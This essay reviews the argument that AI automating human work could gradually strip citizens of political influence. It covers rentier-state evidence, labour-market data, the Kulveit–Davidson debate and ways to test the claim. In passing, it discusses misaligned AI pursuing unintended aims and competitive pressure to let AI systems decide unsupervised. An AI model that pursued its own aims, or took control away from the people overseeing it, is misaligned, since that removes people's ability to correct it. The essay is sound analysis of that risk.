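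Von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) reviews research on why democracies arose. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, and points out that countries with heavily armed citizens aren't noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of a threat that can also come from strikes and riots. The review also concentrates on transitions that rulers led or assisted, which leaves out the revolutions where fear probably mattered most.

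Von Knebel finds more support for two other needs as sources of people's influence. Rulers needed large armies, and most European universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. Owners of capital increasingly needed educated workers, which made public education attractive to them. AI could reduce both needs by automating weapons and doing skilled work.

This history supports the first premise, but people's rights have only loosely matched how much they were needed. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a major war. Swiss women had worked for generations before they could vote in federal elections in 1971. Campaigning and changing beliefs must have mattered too.

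### States that live on oil

Some governments, many of them in oil-producing countries, already get most of their revenue without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call these rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments are less accountable because citizens who pay no tax have less reason to demand a say, and because the government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict a similar "intelligence curse" in automated economies, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

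Researchers disagree about whether oil has this effect. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that these countries might have been authoritarian anyway. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from before they relied on oil, and found no tendency for growing reliance on resources to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined their data and replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to receive much more of the revenue.

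If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI wealth depends on who collects it. A country whose government owned its AI companies, or taxed a few of them heavily, would resemble an oil state more than a country whose AI profits went to millions of shareholders. There is also better evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power than that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one.

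Von Knebel's review suggests a different mechanism, based on how easily owners can move their assets abroad. The owners of an oil field can't move it, so they fear the taxes that voters might impose and have a reason to oppose democracy. Software is easier to move, though data centres aren't. AI owners might therefore fear voters less than oil owners do, but voters would also find them harder to tax.

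### How much work AI has replaced

The evidence so far shows rapid change in a few places and modest change in the economy as a whole. In a Census Bureau survey cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Firms that draft a few emails with AI count the same in this figure as firms that have automated a department.

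In an August 2026 update to their study of young American workers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Some of this gap could have other causes, such as technology companies cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. Fewer openings for beginners could still have lasting effects, because beginners normally go on to become experienced reviewers.

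Work is shifting to AI fastest inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led. An AI developer is also likely to automate its work earlier than a hospital or a building firm.

All three measures are relevant to whether AI can replace people's work, and the spread of AI among firms is weak evidence that using it helps them compete. None of them measures political influence or can establish how far replacement will go. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that current models differ widely in their forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable.

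Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that AI might replace more human work than earlier machines did. Those machines took over manual tasks, and people moved to work that required more thought. If AI takes over that work as well, there may be "no more rungs left on the cognitive ladder for us to climb". Carvalho describes the resulting loss of democratic institutions as unlikely but catastrophic.

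### Whether competition forces people to hand over control

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose business to companies that move faster by letting AI decide. Armies and governments would face similar pressure from foreign rivals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that such pressure could begin before AI works alone. People who let an assistant make many of their judgements may work faster than people who make their own, and could displace them. More of the work would then reflect values that no person had chosen.

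Davidson replies that competition rewards letting AI do the work but not letting it keep the profits. An owner could let an AI system run a factory unsupervised and still collect the income. He also thinks coordination is feasible because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and governments can regulate the companies.

One of the paper's authors answered that leaders may knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a lifetime of wealth in exchange for losing control later. Each leader who does so puts pressure on the rest. Leaders who want to cooperate must also agree on how to divide the gains. Neither side has measured how strong the pressure is. The training pauses of 2026 show that a company can resist it for days or weeks, which is too short to settle the question.

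### Can rights outlast the need for people's work?

Critics of the argument point out that people would keep their legal rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, notes that people would still vote for representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute the gains from automation. Davidson adds that people would still own capital, and that a government could tax any income AI systems earn at more than 50%.

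An invented example shows the effect of that tax. Suppose households own 90% of all capital, earn 10% a year on it and spend half of what they earn. AI-run businesses that pay no dividends own the other 10%, earn the same return and reinvest all of it. After 50 years, households are about 11 times richer but own only 47% of all capital. A 50% tax on the businesses' returns would stop the decline in households' share, because both groups' capital would then grow by 5% a year. Davidson would also question why such businesses should exist, since companies today have owners who can demand dividends.

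Pensioners keep political influence after they stop working. Many rich countries have generous public pensions that politicians are reluctant to cut, partly because pensioners vote in large numbers. But younger workers also support pensions because they expect to need one, and the state still depends on those workers. The example therefore shows that a right can protect a minority whose work nobody needs, but it is less informative about a society in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

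The situation of citizens in some Gulf monarchies may resemble relative disempowerment. The state uses oil revenue to give them secure jobs and benefits, but they have little say in how it governs. However, these citizens mostly never had the political rights that, according to the argument, people would lose.

Kulveit replied to Davidson that votes, property and taxes all depend on the state to enforce them, so people would rely more on the state at a time when it had less need of them. He also compared people's future position to that of the British king. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he can't spend them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud gave the similar example of English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

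The royal example shows that a title can remain after the power is gone. But English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688 after an invasion that many leading politicians supported. People losing power on a similar scale might also notice and fight back.

Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote creates another difficulty for the argument. They argue that the vote was valuable because it would outlast the threat of revolution. If elites could have withdrawn it as soon as the unrest died down, it would have been no more credible than a promise. The history that best supports the first premise therefore also suggests that formal rights can long outlast the pressure that produced them. The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument, even though people can lose the effective power behind a right while keeping the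 right itself.

### Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

Davidson accepts that governments might neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need, but he expects power to move to the people who own capital and run AI companies and states, who would still have human aims. He doesn't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose control too, unless their AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued aims their developers didn't intend. Truthful AI advisers could warn these leaders in time.

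Kulveit answered that the people nominally in charge of a large institution often serve it more than they direct it. An AI system that faithfully advanced a ministry's interests might therefore leave the minister with little to do except approve its decisions. Davidson asked why ministers wouldn't anticipate this and change the system's goals.

Davidson's argument is stronger so far, because the paper never describes in detail how such well-informed people would lose control. But the weaker conclusion, that most people lose influence while a few keep it, depends on weaker assumptions and would still be bad for a benefits claimant who wants to challenge a scoring system. Carvalho argues that if elites stopped depending on workers, they would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income.

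### Organised resistance and AI assistants

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument treats people as onlookers. The feedback loops it describes mostly make matters worse, but people have organised against changes that threatened them, from the machine-breaking Luddites of 1811 to the screenwriters of 2023. Jedlička also doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere. For example, the European Union's tradition of labour rights and social security might absorb the loss of jobs better than American institutions would.

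Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think automated surveillance and policing could prevent effective protest. Jedlička's own examples also leave room for doubt about whether resistance would work, since the Luddites' direct effect was short-lived and the screenwriters won while the studios still needed their scripts. Resistance may therefore be much more effective before AI replaces people's work than afterwards.

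AI could also make people better at defending their interests. An assistant could read a 2,000-page bill overnight and tell a tenants' group which clause affects its members. Davidson thinks an AI representative for every citizen could solve many of the problems of overseeing an automated state, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such representatives. But AI would also help rulers. Von Knebel expects it to improve autocrats' ability to process information, which has been one of their main weaknesses. Citizens would gain only if their assistants were about as capable as the government's and worked for the citizens rather than for the company that supplied the assistants.

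### What would count for or against the argument

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, its share of major corporate decisions, the complexity of laws, and how much elections still affect outcomes. They also warn that the economy could look healthy while people lost influence. That may be true, but it means that good economic news wouldn't be evidence against their prediction, so the prediction needs other tests.

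| What to watch over the next few years | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | It falls far below its long-run level as AI spreads | It stays near that level although AI can do most office work |
| Public services and civil rights where wages lose importance | They shrink more than in similar places that still depend on wages | They hold up or improve |
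| Laws on AI that voters want and companies oppose | Legislators drop them or officials stop enforcing them | They pass and still bind companies when compliance is expensive |
| Owners and officials who rely on AI | They can't reverse decisions they dislike | They reverse such decisions when they choose to |

The first row tests only whether AI replaces labour. If labour's share of income stayed high because AI couldn't do the work, the rest of the argument would remain untested. The second and third rows matter most for the disputed premise about formal rights. The last row could help show whether everyone would lose influence or only most people.

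To test the argument, researchers would have to compare countries or regions that had similar political trends before AI replaced much work in some of them. The argument would gain support if rights then declined faster where AI had replaced much work, and only after wages and tax revenue from workers had fallen there. A decline in democracy alone wouldn't be enough, because democracy was already declining for other reasons. V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, estimates that 41% of the world's population lives in countries that are becoming more authoritarian (cited in Fortune, 2026).

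A few years of data couldn't establish that a loss of influence is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. If the citizens of even one heavily automated country lost a right and later won it back against their government's wishes, that would be evidence against permanence.
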